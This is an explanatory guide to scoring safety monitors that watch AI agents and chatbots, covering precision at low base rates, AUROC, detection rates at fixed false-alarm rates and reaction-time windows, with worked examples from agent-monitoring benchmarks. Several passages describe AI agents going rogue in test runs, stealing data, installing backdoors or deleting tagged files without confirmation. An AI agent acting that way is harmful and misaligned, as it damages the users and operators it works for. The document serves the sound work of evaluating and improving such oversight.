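# How to report the accuracy of a safety classifier for rare events

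## Events, alarms and error rates when misbehaviour is rare

A safety classifier is a program that reads what an AI system does, or what people ask of it, and raises an alarm at signs of misbehaviour or attack. Companies use these programs on chatbot conversations to catch requests for help with fraud or weapons. They also use them on the work of AI agents (systems that carry out a task step by step, using tools such as a command line or a web browser) to catch an agent that wipes a disk or sends customer data to a stranger. Engineers call these programs monitors, guards or guardrails, and *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about a benchmark from the AI safety centre CeSIA, calls them "supervision systems". We use *detector* for all of them.

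The behaviour that detectors look for is rare. OpenAI monitored its coding agents for five months, over tens of millions of runs. The company said about 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert and none set off the highest level, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. That is no more than one moderate alert in 10,000 runs, and many of those came from staff deliberately attacking the system. When nearly every case is harmless, a detector can be right almost all the time without being useful, and even a useful one can raise mostly false alarms.

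### Four outcomes and four rates

An *event* is one real instance of the misbehaviour or attack the detector is meant to catch. A *run* is one complete conversation or agent task, made up of steps, and is the usual unit of counting. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for AI agents, follows the common convention of counting a run as flagged if any step in it sets off the guardrail.

Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator picks a *threshold*, above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more events and bothers more innocent users. Once the threshold stands, every run has one of four outcomes. The detector flags a run that contains an event (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative); it flags a harmless run (a false positive, or false alarm) or lets it pass (a true negative). The rates in common use differ mainly in what they divide by:

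- The *detection rate* is the share of events that the detector catches. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless runs that the detector flags, also known as the false positive rate.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that point to a real event.
- The *base rate* is the share of all runs in real use that contain an event. It is a fact about the traffic, and no improvement to the detector changes it.

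### An invented test

The table below shows a hypothetical test, with numbers round enough to follow by hand. A detector with a fixed threshold monitors an AI agent. Five attackers, A to E, each steer the agent through 40 attack runs, and each attack run contains exactly one event. The *onset* is the first step at which the misbehaviour is present.

| Invented test | Runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
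| **Harmless runs** | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% |
| **Attack runs** | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| *By type:* data theft | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Destructive action | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Credential misuse | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Sabotage | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| *By attacker:* A | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |
| B | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| C | 40 | 37 | 92.5% |
| D | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| E | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| *By first alarm:* before onset | 200 | 12 | 6% |
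| At onset or within the next 3 steps | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| Later | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The detection rate is 170 out of 200, or 85%, and the false-alarm rate is 20 out of 20,000, or 0.1%. An alarm at any step counts as a detection here, although one raised after the data has leaked may not help anyone. Counts as small as 3 in 10 need an uncertainty interval before anyone relies on them.

In the test, 170 of the 190 alarms are correct, a precision of 89%. Operators should not expect precision this high in deployment.

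### From the test to a million real runs

The testers put an attack in about one in a hundred of the test runs. Suppose that in real use, 100 out of one million runs contain an event, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. At a detection rate of 85%, the detector catches 85 events and misses 15. The other 999,900 runs are harmless, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector flags about 1,000 of them. The operator therefore receives about 1,085 alarms, of which 85 are real, so precision is 85 / 1,085, or about 8%.

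Nothing about the detector has changed between the two calculations. If *b* is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = (*b* × *D*) / (*b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

When events are rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, and the ratio of true alarms to false ones is roughly *b* × *D* / *F*. An event ten times rarer therefore needs a false-alarm rate ten times lower to keep about the same precision. In a worked example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1 interaction in 100 is an attack. When 1 in 1,000 is an attack, a defence that still stops 90% of them must interfere with only 0.1% of harmless interactions to reach 47.4%.

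Operators rarely know their base rate, so the same paper advises them to report precision over a plausible range of base rates. For the invented detector, the range looks like this.

| Base rate | Events per million runs | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 990 | 90% | 99.75% | 99.00% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 | 999 | 46% | 99.89% | 99.90% |
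| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 85 | 1,000 | 8% | 99.90% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8.5 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 99.90% | 99.999% |

Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on the kind of misbehaviour and on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer who picks runs at random finds an event once in 10,000 tries, while one who works through the alarms finds an event about once in 13. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the 85 catches take around 180 hours of work. That is reasonable for attempted sabotage of a power grid but far too much for rude language. If an alarm automatically cuts off the user, some 1,000 innocent people lose their session.

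Published evaluations show the same fall in precision. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision between 0.97 and 0.99, but notes that 87% of its runs (144 of 165) were failures, a rate that no real deployment matches. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates precision at low attack rates for agents that an attacker has taken over. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, one detector had a precision of 7.6% when attacks made up 2% of runs, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of runs, its precision was 0.4%.

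*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) concludes that the detection rate and the false-alarm rate carry over from one pool of cases to another, while precision does not. The formula supports this, but the false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless runs the testers chose. In the study of hijacked agents, precision at the same 2% was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. The 0.1% from the invented test is therefore informative about real use only if its 20,000 harmless runs resemble the real traffic. This is the easier half of the problem, because harmless traffic is plentiful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets its thresholds from scores on harmless runs alone, because a deployer can do this without waiting for attacks.

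### Accuracy, and the tornadoes of 1884

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the detector gets right. For the million runs above, the detector makes 15 misses and about 1,000 false alarms, so its accuracy is about 99.90%. A detector that never raises an alarm makes only 100 mistakes, so its accuracy is higher, at 99.99%, even though it catches no misbehaviour.

Compared with a detector that never raises an alarm, a working detector gains one correct answer for each event it catches and loses one for each false alarm. It is therefore less accurate exactly when false alarms outnumber caught events, meaning that precision is below 50%. For the hypothetical detector, this happens when events are rarer than about 1 in 850 runs.

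*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how meteorologists had this argument in the nineteenth century. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts of whether conditions would favour tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States from March to May 1884. In July he published results showing that more than 95% of the forecasts were correct.

Murphy pooled Finley's figures by month and forecast period, and corrected one misprinted total from 549 forecasts to 540. Finley forecast tornadoes 100 times, and they appeared 28 of those times (6 + 11 + 8 + 3). He forecast no tornado 2,703 times and was wrong 23 times. The four counts (28, 72, 23 and 2,680) add up to 2,803 and match those in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre. Accuracy is 2,708 / 2,803, or 96.6%.

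Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that the method contained a "serious fallacy". Someone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. By the rule above, this is more accurate than the method because the method produced 72 false alarms and only 28 catches.

Yet Finley's forecasts were not worthless. He caught 28 of 51 tornado occasions, a detection rate of 55%, with a false-alarm rate of 72 / 2,752, or 2.6%. (Weather forecasters also use a "false alarm *ratio*", which is the share of alarms that are false and here comes to 72%. The two names differ by one word and the two numbers by a factor of almost thirty, so a reader of either had better check the denominator.)

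Gilbert and others looked for a better single number. Gilbert first proposed dividing the catches by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 28 / 123, or 0.228. He acknowledged that this score rises and falls with how common the phenomenon is. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a score equivalent to the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Peirce's score does not change with the base rate, so for the invented detector it is 0.849 both in the test and in real use. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it does not help a manager decide how many reviewers to hire.

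Modern summary scores have the same problem. F1, the usual choice in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The invented detector has an F1 of 0.87 in the test and 0.14 over the million runs. The CeSIA benchmark gives half the weight of its overall score to the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts. Cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise such a score by less than half a point out of 100, even though it would spare the operator of a million runs about 9,000 false alarms.

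Accuracy does not show which kind of mistake a detector makes, even on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, where the base rate does not distort it. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) compared language models as content moderators on seven such test sets. One model with 54% accuracy flagged 85% of the harmless content. Another with 68% accuracy flagged only 10% of the harmless content but missed 54% of the harmful content.

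### The ROC curve and the area under it

All the figures so far are for a single threshold. To compare detectors without choosing one, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and it runs from the point where the detector flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn event gets a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless run, with ties counting as half.

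The area under the ROC curve is attractive because it does not depend on the base rate. But it weights all false-alarm rates equally, and an operator dealing with rare events can tolerate only very low ones. False-alarm rates from 0 to 0.1% take up one thousandth of the horizontal axis, so the area changes by at most 0.001 whether a detector catches nothing or everything in that range.

Two hypothetical detectors show how the area under the ROC curve can favour the detector that catches fewer events at a low false-alarm rate. The first scores 1% of harmless runs above every event, and every event above the remaining harmless runs, so its area is 0.99. The second scores 85% of events above every harmless run and ranks the other 15% at random among the harmless runs, so its area is 0.925. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the first catches no events and the second catches 85%.

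The remedy is to fix a low false-alarm rate and report the detection rate at that level, such as "85% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%". An online post called *PSA* urges researchers who build detectors of misaligned AI to report detection rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to draw the ROC curve with logarithmic axes so that the low end is visible. Its author came from privacy research, where an attack that exposes one person in a thousand with certainty is far more serious than one that guesses slightly better than chance about everybody, though both may have the same area under the ROC curve. The post was a response to work from Anthropic in which most of the detectors had areas of around 99%, too close together to tell the detectors apart.

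The report should give the rate measured in the test, not the rate the developers aimed for. A second detector in the study of hijacked agents had a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68% in the test.

### What reasoning does at low false-alarm rates

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this choice of measure can matter. The paper tested whether a language model is a better detector when it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It compared models with and without this reasoning on two tasks: detecting unsafe prompts and responses, and detecting hallucinations, which are answers that the supplied documents do not support. The score was the probability that the model assigned to the word for its verdict. The results for two of the models, averaged over the test sets for each task, are as follows.

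| | Safety model, with reasoning | Safety model, without | Hallucination model, with reasoning | Hallucination model, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |

The safety model is a Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on safety data, and the hallucination model is Lynx-8B. Both are more accurate with reasoning. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, both catch fewer events with reasoning than without, and the safety model catches fewer by a factor of almost three. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the rate in the invented test, the safety model catches 3.7% of events with reasoning and 19.8% without.

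Choosing by accuracy gives the wrong mode for both the hallucination model and the safety model. Choosing by AUROC gives the wrong mode only for the hallucination model; for the safety model, it gives the same mode as the detection rate at 1%. The evidence against AUROC is therefore more mixed than the evidence against accuracy.

Reasoning can hurt because, as Chegini and colleagues found, it pushes scores towards 0 and 1 for wrong verdicts as well as right ones. In one example, the model first gave a safe prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. A mistake made with that much confidence ranks among the real events at the top, and no threshold can exclude it without also missing those events. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that, in the extreme case, if 3% of harmless runs receive the maximum score, every threshold that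 flags anything has a false-alarm rate of at least 3%.

Coarse scores have the same problem. Chegini and colleagues had a model called QwQ-32B state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, without reasoning. At a 1% false alarm rate, its detection rate was zero on five of nine safety sets. On one of those five, XSTest, the word-probability score had reached 94.9%.

The effect did not hold on a set of questions about Covid-19, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without, both at a 1% false alarm rate. Using the plain average of the two modes' scores raised the share caught to 79.2%.

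*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) later reported a similar result, with a detection rate of 44.8% at a 1% false-alarm rate for a small classifier that gives only a label, against 10.1% for a guard that reasons first. But the two also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the gap cannot be attributed to reasoning alone. Na held the underlying model fixed only when comparing F1, where reasoning made almost no difference on the main model (81.35 with it, 81.42 without). This fits poorly with the accuracy gains that Chegini and colleagues found, and neither paper settles how much reasoning helps a detector on average.

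## Counting a detection as correct within a reaction-time window

A *reaction-time window* is the period in which an alarm must occur to count as correct, because someone can act on it only during that period. In the invented test, all 170 alarms count towards the 85% detection rate, but 40 came more than three steps after the misbehaviour began and 12 came before it began. Those 52 alarms may be of little use to an operator who hoped to stop the agent while it was misbehaving.

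### A flag at any point

Many published evaluations, including *DreamGuard*, use no window and accept an alarm at any step. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule for detectors that guard Anthropic's chatbots against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These detectors read an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. One comparison used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract such help. A language model graded the harmfulness of each complete answer, but the researchers counted an attack as defeated if the detector flagged the answer at any point while it was being written. They acknowledge in a footnote that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

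Suppose an answer runs to 1,000 words, the dangerous instructions fill the first 600, and the flag comes at word 900. A user who watches the answer appear already has the instructions by then, yet the rule counts the flag as a successful defence. The size of the error depends on how many flags come that late, which a count of flagged answers does not show.

The rule is accurate if the operator holds back the whole answer until the detector has checked it. It also suits actions that would come after the answer anyway, such as closing an attacker's account. The any-point rate is therefore worth publishing, as long as readers don't mistake it for the share of harm prevented.

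### Where the window opens and closes

The simpler window starts at the onset and lasts *k* steps. If the onset is at step *o* and the first alarm at step *a*, the alarm counts when

*o* ≤ *a* ≤ *o* + *k*

With the onset at step 10 and *k* = 3, alarms at steps 10, 11, 12 and 13 count. This window is four steps long because it includes the onset step, so the windows in two reports that both use "within three steps" can differ by one step.

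The other window ends at the harm minus the time needed to stop it. If the harm happens at step *h* and stopping the agent takes *r* steps, the alarm counts when

*o* ≤ *a* ≤ *h* − *r*

If the onset is at step 10, the harm is at step 16 and intervention takes 2 steps, alarms at steps 10 to 14 count as correct. An alarm at step 15 detects the misbehaviour but comes too late to prevent the harm. (The formula applies if a stop arriving at step 16 takes effect before that step executes. Otherwise, the window closes one step earlier.) The *lead time* is the time from the alarm to the harm, *h* − *a*, so an alarm at step 11 has a lead time of five steps.

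A window counted from the onset needs only one label per run, and it works even if nobody can tell when the harm happened, as when a thief uses stolen passwords months later. But it allows the same detection delay for an agent that deletes a database with one command as for one that spends forty steps copying files. A window counted back from the harm adapts to each event, but it needs a second label and a measured response time.

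Some researchers open the window earlier, at the first visible sign of danger. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) marked two points in each of 1,139 simulated agent runs: the earliest signal, and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one example, the agent learns that some files carry a "critical asset" tag and later orders their deletion without confirmation. An interruption counts as well timed if it comes when the tag appears or later, but before the deletion order. If the window opened only at the misbehaviour itself, the same interruption would be premature.

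*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) splits this period further to train a guardrail, labelling the first visible sign, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. Between the sign and the violation, the training reward is +1 for asking the user a question and +0.5 for stopping the agent. At the last preventable step, stopping earns +1 and asking earns −1. These rewards are sensible for a detector that can ask questions. A detector that can only shut the agent down, like the one in the invented test, has more reason to wait for the violation.

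### Setting the length from measured response times

The response time *r* runs from when the evidence appears to when the agent stops, so it includes the time the detector takes to run. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports how much time guardrails for robots and similar agents add to an average harmless task. A guardrail that only matches fixed rules added almost no time, those that make a single call to a small fine-tuned model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and one that reasons about every action added 22.81 seconds.

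Then someone or something has to act. *AIR* (2026), which describes an incident-response system for agents, measures how long it takes to confirm an incident, to contain it and recover from it, and to write a new rule against repeats. The new rule comes too late to help with the current incident, so the time spent writing it does not belong in *r*. Recovery time does not belong there either if the operator can contain the agent first and repair the damage later, so containment is worth timing separately.

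*Approved Too Late* (2026) converts the delay from seconds to steps by dividing it by the length of one step and rounding up, so a 2-second delay with 0.25-second steps is 8 steps. The delay starts when the system takes the observation that the guardrail will evaluate, not when the guardrail returns its result. Because delays vary between calls, an operator should take *r* from the slow end of their distribution, such as the 95th percentile. If *r* were the median, half of the responses to an alarm at the very end of the window would come too late.

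Suppose an agent takes one step every 20 seconds, with the onset at step 10 and the harm at step 16. An automatic pause that takes up to 30 seconds uses 2 steps, which leaves a window from step 10 to step 14. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to read an alarm before deciding uses 30 steps, so no alarm after the onset could be on time. Such events should stay in the denominator, since the deployment cannot prevent them. The report should also count them separately, because pausing the agent before the review would help, unlike a better detector.

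If the agent waits for a verdict before every action, *r* can shrink to zero, and a slow detector delays the user without reducing safety. This is true when the agent edits files nobody else touches, but not when it controls machinery, because an approval may be based on conditions that have since changed. *Approved Too Late* studies this danger.

### Three scores for the invented test

With a window that closes three steps after the onset, the same 200 attack runs give three different scores.

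| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, alarm at any step | 170 / 200 | 85% |
| On-time detection rate | 118 / 200 | 59% |
| On-time share of detections | 118 / 170 | 69% |

The *on-time detection rate* is the share of all events whose first alarm falls inside the reaction-time window. Operators need this figure because it measures how often an attack sets off an alarm in time for someone to use it. The on-time share of detections leaves out the 30 events that the detector missed altogether. Multiplying that share by the detection rate gives the on-time detection rate (0.694 × 0.85 = 0.59).

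The on-time share of detections can rise when the detector catches fewer events. If the developers raise the threshold and the detector loses only its 40 late alarms, the share rises from 69% to 118 / 130, or 91%, although the detector catches no event any sooner. If it also loses 18 of its on-time alarms, the share is 100 / 112, or 89%, still well above 69%, but the on-time detection rate has dropped from 59% to 50%. The share rises whenever fewer than 69% of the lost detections were on time.

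Sun and colleagues report an "On-Time" rate equal to 100 minus the percentages of early and late interruptions, so a monitor that never interrupts would score 100% unless runs without an interruption count as late. Their stricter measure, "Perfect", requires an interruption inside the window and the right category of risk. The best of 16 models scored 40.74% on "Perfect". On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.61% of runs.

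### Rogue coding agents and a guardrail that fires at random

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the timing of alarms, with 9,429 runs of coding agents, each 3 to 20 steps long. The team listed 127 incident patterns from agents it had monitored at work, public databases of attacks and vulnerabilities, and reports of AI failures. GPT-4o and Claude 3 then wrote pairs of runs, with the same task for both runs in a pair. In one, the agent does its job, and in the other it goes rogue at a step the prompt specifies, for example by copying out data or installing a backdoor.

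The main results come from 216 held-out runs, 108 rogue and 108 clean, based on incident templates that played no part in developing the detectors. Each detector saw one step at a time, before the step executed, and only its first flag counted. The authors define two measures of timing. If *o* is the first rogue step and *a* the first flagged step, then

Early Intervention Rate = (rogue runs with *o* ≤ *a* ≤ *o* + 3) / (rogue runs with any flag)

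Intervention Gap = average of *a* − *o* over rogue runs with any flag

The Early Intervention Rate is another name for the on-time share of detections. A flag before the onset does not count toward it and makes the Intervention Gap negative. The paper also defines the product of the Early Intervention Rate and the detection rate, which is the on-time detection rate. The table adds this product, rounded.

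| Detector | Detection rate | Early Intervention Rate | On-time detection rate | Intervention Gap (steps) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 0.89 | 85% | −0.4 | 5.6% |
| Patterns first, judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 0.40 | 30% | −2.7 | 44.4% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 0.23 | 20% | −5.0 | 77.8% |
| 23 categories of behavioural rules | 24.1% | 0.08 | 2% | −5.3 | 25.0% |

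The guardrail with 847 text patterns has a detection rate of 86%, but its Early Intervention Rate of 0.23 is no better than the 0.24 of a detector that flags every run at a random step. On average, it fired five steps before anything had gone wrong. It also flagged 78% of the clean runs, so its detection rate mostly reflects how often it flags runs of any kind. The comparison is based on about 93 detected runs, and the reported 95% interval for the 0.23 is 0.15 to 0.32. The guardrail's timing could therefore be somewhat better or worse than chance, but it is far worse than the judge's.

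The paper defines its random baseline as the chance that a random step between the onset and the end of the run falls inside the window. For a 13-step run with the onset at step 7, that is 4 in 7, or 57%. The reported baseline of 0.24 is far too low for this formula. It fits better with a step drawn from the whole run, which is also a fairer comparison for detectors that can fire early. The results also list a rate of 0.12 for a coin-flip detector, which flags half the runs at a random step. Dividing its correct detections by flagged runs only should also give 0.24, while dividing by all rogue runs gives the reported 0.12.

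The choice of denominator also changes the ranking of the better detectors. The Early Intervention Rate, which excludes missed runs, was 0.97 with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, 0.93 with Claude Opus 4 and 0.89 with GPT-4.1-mini. But o4-mini detected fewer rogue runs than the other two. Out of all 108 rogue runs, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each caught about 92 on time and Opus 4 caught 93, so o4-mini's eight-point lead over GPT-4.1-mini disappears when missed runs are included.

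Averaging the gap over detected runs causes a similar problem because it leaves out missed events. Early and late alarms also cancel out, so one alarm five steps early and another five steps late average to zero. Liu, Srinivasan and Meyers (2019), in *Early Detection of Influenza outbreaks in the United States*, assigned each missed event a delay equal to the full length of the window, so an algorithm could not improve its average delay by ignoring difficult outbreaks.

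The results of Felicia and colleagues may not fully carry over to real agents. Language models wrote every run, and the researchers acknowledge that the runs are cleaner than real logs. The agent's misbehavior was already decided when the model wrote the first line of a rogue run, and the steps before the onset differ from those in the clean twin. Some early flags may therefore be reactions to unintended hints in those steps.

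The numbers also depend heavily on which runs are included. On a larger set of 639 rogue runs, the judge's Early Intervention Rate was 0.59 instead of 0.89, while the pattern guardrail's was 0.26. The judge's rate was therefore little more than twice the guardrail's, instead of almost four times. The paper attributes the differences between the sets to the clean runs in the larger one, which came from the templates used to develop the patterns. That may account for the changed false-alarm rates, but not for the changed Early Intervention Rates, which are calculated without clean runs.

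The justification for *k* = 3 is also weak. The authors say that three steps match the median response time of production monitoring systems, and cite a survey of intrusion detection from 2000. The source is old, and the reasoning is backwards. A slow responder needs an earlier alarm, so a longer response time should shorten the window. If harm usually follows six steps after the onset, *k* should be four when stopping the agent takes two steps and one when it takes five.

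### The artificial pancreas

Engineers of medical devices faced the same scoring problem some years earlier. An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose and sets the dose of an insulin pump. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) designed a monitor that checks each dose before the pump delivers it. They tested it on simulated patients by injecting faults into the control software. Each simulation covered about 12 hours in five-minute steps.

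A good monitor raises its alarm before the patient is in danger. Scoring each step separately would penalise this, because an alarm raised an hour early falls on a step labelled "no hazard". The paper therefore counts an alarm as correct if it falls within a tolerance window of length δ before the hazard.

| | Hazard within δ | No hazard within δ |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True positive: the hazard follows an alarm by no more than δ | False positive: no hazard occurs in the δ after the alarm |
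| **No alarm** | False negative: the hazard occurs with no alarm in the δ before it | True negative: no hazard occurs in the δ after a step without an alarm |

They also scored whole simulations. Normally, an alarm at any time in a simulation with a hazard would count as a detection. To avoid crediting lucky alarms raised before the fault, they split each simulation at the moment of the fault and scored the two parts separately.

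The tolerance window limits how early an alarm may come but sets no minimum lead time, so an alarm in the same five minutes as the hazard still counts as a true positive. The paper therefore reports lead time separately, as "reaction time". On average, hazards arose about three hours after the fault, and the paper's own monitor gave about two hours' warning.

They then connected the alarms to an automatic correction of the insulin dose and ran the simulations again. Their monitor had missed no more than about 2% of hazards under the tolerance window, but the corrections prevented only 54% of hazards. They attribute this partly to the insulin pump being the only means of treatment in the simulation. A monitor based on a decision tree gave the longest warning, but it prevented just 40.3% of hazards and caused 227 new ones through needless corrections, compared with 8 for their monitor.

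An alarm inside the window makes it possible to prevent harm but does not guarantee it will be prevented. For an AI agent, testers can check how often harm is prevented by connecting the detector to the actual stop mechanism, repeating the attack runs and counting the harms that still occur.

### Cases that the definition has to settle

Twelve alarms in the invented test are *premature*, meaning that they come before the onset in a run that later contains an event. They don't count toward the on-time detection rate. The detector flags 0.1% of harmless runs, so if attack runs looked like harmless runs before the onset, 200 of them would produce at most about 0.2 premature alarms. Twelve is far more than that, so either the detector picks up real preparations for the attack or the annotators placed the onset too late.

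Training can cause premature alarms too. Cunningham and colleagues describe two conversations with the same harmless opening, only one of which turns harmful. Training the detector to predict the whole conversation's label at every word pushes it towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening. They avoided this by giving most weight to the words where the detector was most confident of harm.

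The harm from a premature alarm depends on the response it triggers. If the alarm shuts the agent down, it prevents the attack but also stops the legitimate work. Gu and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to write a report that uses personal data. An alarm as soon as the data appears would wrongly block the report. If the alarm instead goes to a reviewer who finds nothing and lets the agent continue, a later alarm can still be in time.

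This affects how to score several alarms for one event. Suppose the onset is at step 10 and the detector raises alarms at steps 7 and 11. Felicia and colleagues would score only the alarm at step 7 and give no credit. In *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026) instead count a warning as valid if it comes three to seven days before a new period of mildew risk. One valid alert is enough to detect the event, and the earliest valid alert sets the lead time. If one valid alert is enough, the alarm at step 11 counts.

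Scoring only the first alarm is right for a detector that halts the run, because the run would never reach step 11. Accepting any valid alarm is right when a person reviews each one, but a detector that raises an alarm at every step would score 100%. Dimitrovski and colleagues guard against this by grouping alerts on consecutive days into episodes and reporting how many episodes were false. The invented test uses the first alarm and counts each event once, however many alarms follow.

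One alarm can also fall into the windows of two events. With onsets at steps 10 and 12 and *k* = 3, an alarm at step 13 is on time for both. If the response to the alarm stops the agent, both events count as detected. If the response only does something narrower, such as blocking one internet address, only the event it resolves should count. Either way, the alarm counts as one correct alarm in the precision calculation.

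Sometimes two apparent events are one. In the vineyard study, a new event begins only after at least five days without disease risk, so a shorter interruption does not split an episode in two. Testers face the same choice when an agent copies the same database in four consecutive steps, which could count as one event or four. They should set the minimum gap between events before scoring, because it changes the number of events in the denominator.

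A run may end before its window closes. If the onset is at step 19 of a 20-step run and *k* = 3, only steps 19 and 20 are available. The event still belongs in the denominator, and a detector that raises no alarm still misses it. But every alarm from the onset onwards counts as on time, so the run cannot show that a detector is slow. This is common in short runs. Felicia and colleagues say they drew the length of each run evenly from 3 to 20 steps and the onset evenly from the second step to the second-to-last. Under that scheme, about 44% of rogue runs end within three steps of the onset. Their benchmark is therefore better at exposing premature alarms than late ones, even though they named their main finding, the "Forensics Trap", after alarms that are useful only for a post-mortem.

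If testers cut off a run at a step limit before the detector raised an alarm, and the window was still open, the alarm might have come in time. Counting such runs as misses gives the lowest possible on-time detection rate, and counting them as on time gives the highest.

Finally, annotators may disagree about the onset. If one places it at step 10 and another at step 12, again with *k* = 3, an alarm at step 11 is on time for the first annotator and premature for the second. An alarm at step 14 is late for the first and on time for the second. If the end of the window is instead counted back from harm at step 16, it stays at step 14 for both annotators, and they disagree only about alarms near the onset.

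Researchers usually summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Felicia and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for the onset step, but their annotators were some of the paper's own authors. Sun and colleagues report 0.756 between two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and human checkers agreed with the models' labels in 90.4% of cases. GPT-4o was the main annotator and also achieved the best "Perfect" score, perhaps partly because it was scored against its own labels. Standard kappa also treats a one-step disagreement the same as a ten-step one, although only the larger disagreement is sure to move an alarm out of a short window.

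Scoring the test once with each annotator's onsets and publishing both on-time detection rates is more informative. The vineyard study separately counts alerts up to two days outside the valid interval as near misses, because its dates come from fungicide treatment records and may not match the true start of the risk. A detector's report can also count alarms one or two steps outside the window as near misses, as long as it leaves them out of the on-time count.

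## How window length and repeated checks change the scores

A longer reaction-time window contains more steps, so more of a detector's alarms fall inside it by chance. Felicia and colleagues accounted for this by comparing their guardrails with a detector that flags a random step. A short formula gives such a comparison for a window of any length. It also shows how false alarms build up when a detector checks the same run many times.

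### What a random detector would score

Suppose a detector ignores the agent and raises an alarm at each step with probability *a*. It stays silent at one step with probability 1 − *a*, and throughout a window of *W* steps with probability (1 − *a*)^*W*. The probability of at least one alarm in the window is therefore

chance level = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*W*

If a detector flags each step independently at random with probability *a* = 5%, it has a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% chance of flagging at least one step in a window of 4, and a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance in a window of 20. A detector that "catches 64% of attacks within 20 steps" may therefore be doing no better than chance.

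Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban (2010), in *Targeted Event Detection*, use this formula as the benchmark for detectors that watch a stream of data. Their version of the ROC curve plots the share of events with an alarm in the window against the share of quiet moments with an alarm. One axis counts whole windows and the other counts single checks, so the curve for random alarms lies above the diagonal. The area under it is *W* / (*W* + 1), which is 0.80 for a window of 4 steps and 0.95 for a window of 20, so an area above 0.5 does not by itself show that a detector is better than random.

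The 64% includes windows in which the detector had already raised a false alarm before the onset. If only the first alarm counts, as in the invented test, the detector must also stay silent through the *m* harmless steps that come first:

chance level for the first alarm = (1 − *a*)^*m* × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*W*)

A detector that fires at random on 5% of steps has a 60% chance of staying silent through 10 harmless steps, so its score for the four-step window that follows drops from 19% to 11%. Firing more often hardly helps, since the best random rate for these lengths, about 8% per step, scores 12%. But if every attack in the test starts at step 11, a timer set to fire at that step gets a perfect score under the first-alarm rule, so testers should vary the step at which attacks start.

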